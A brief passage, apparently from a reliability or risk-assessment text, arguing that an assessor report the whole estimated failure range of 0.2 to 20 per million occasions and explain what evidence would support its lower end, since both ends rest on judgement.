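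The assessor should report the whole range, from 0.2 to 20 failures in a million occasions, and say what evidence would justify the lower end. The midpoint has no special meaning, because both ends rest on judgement. If the design is acceptable only at the lower end, the people who approve it need to know that they are relying on two unmeasured numbers.
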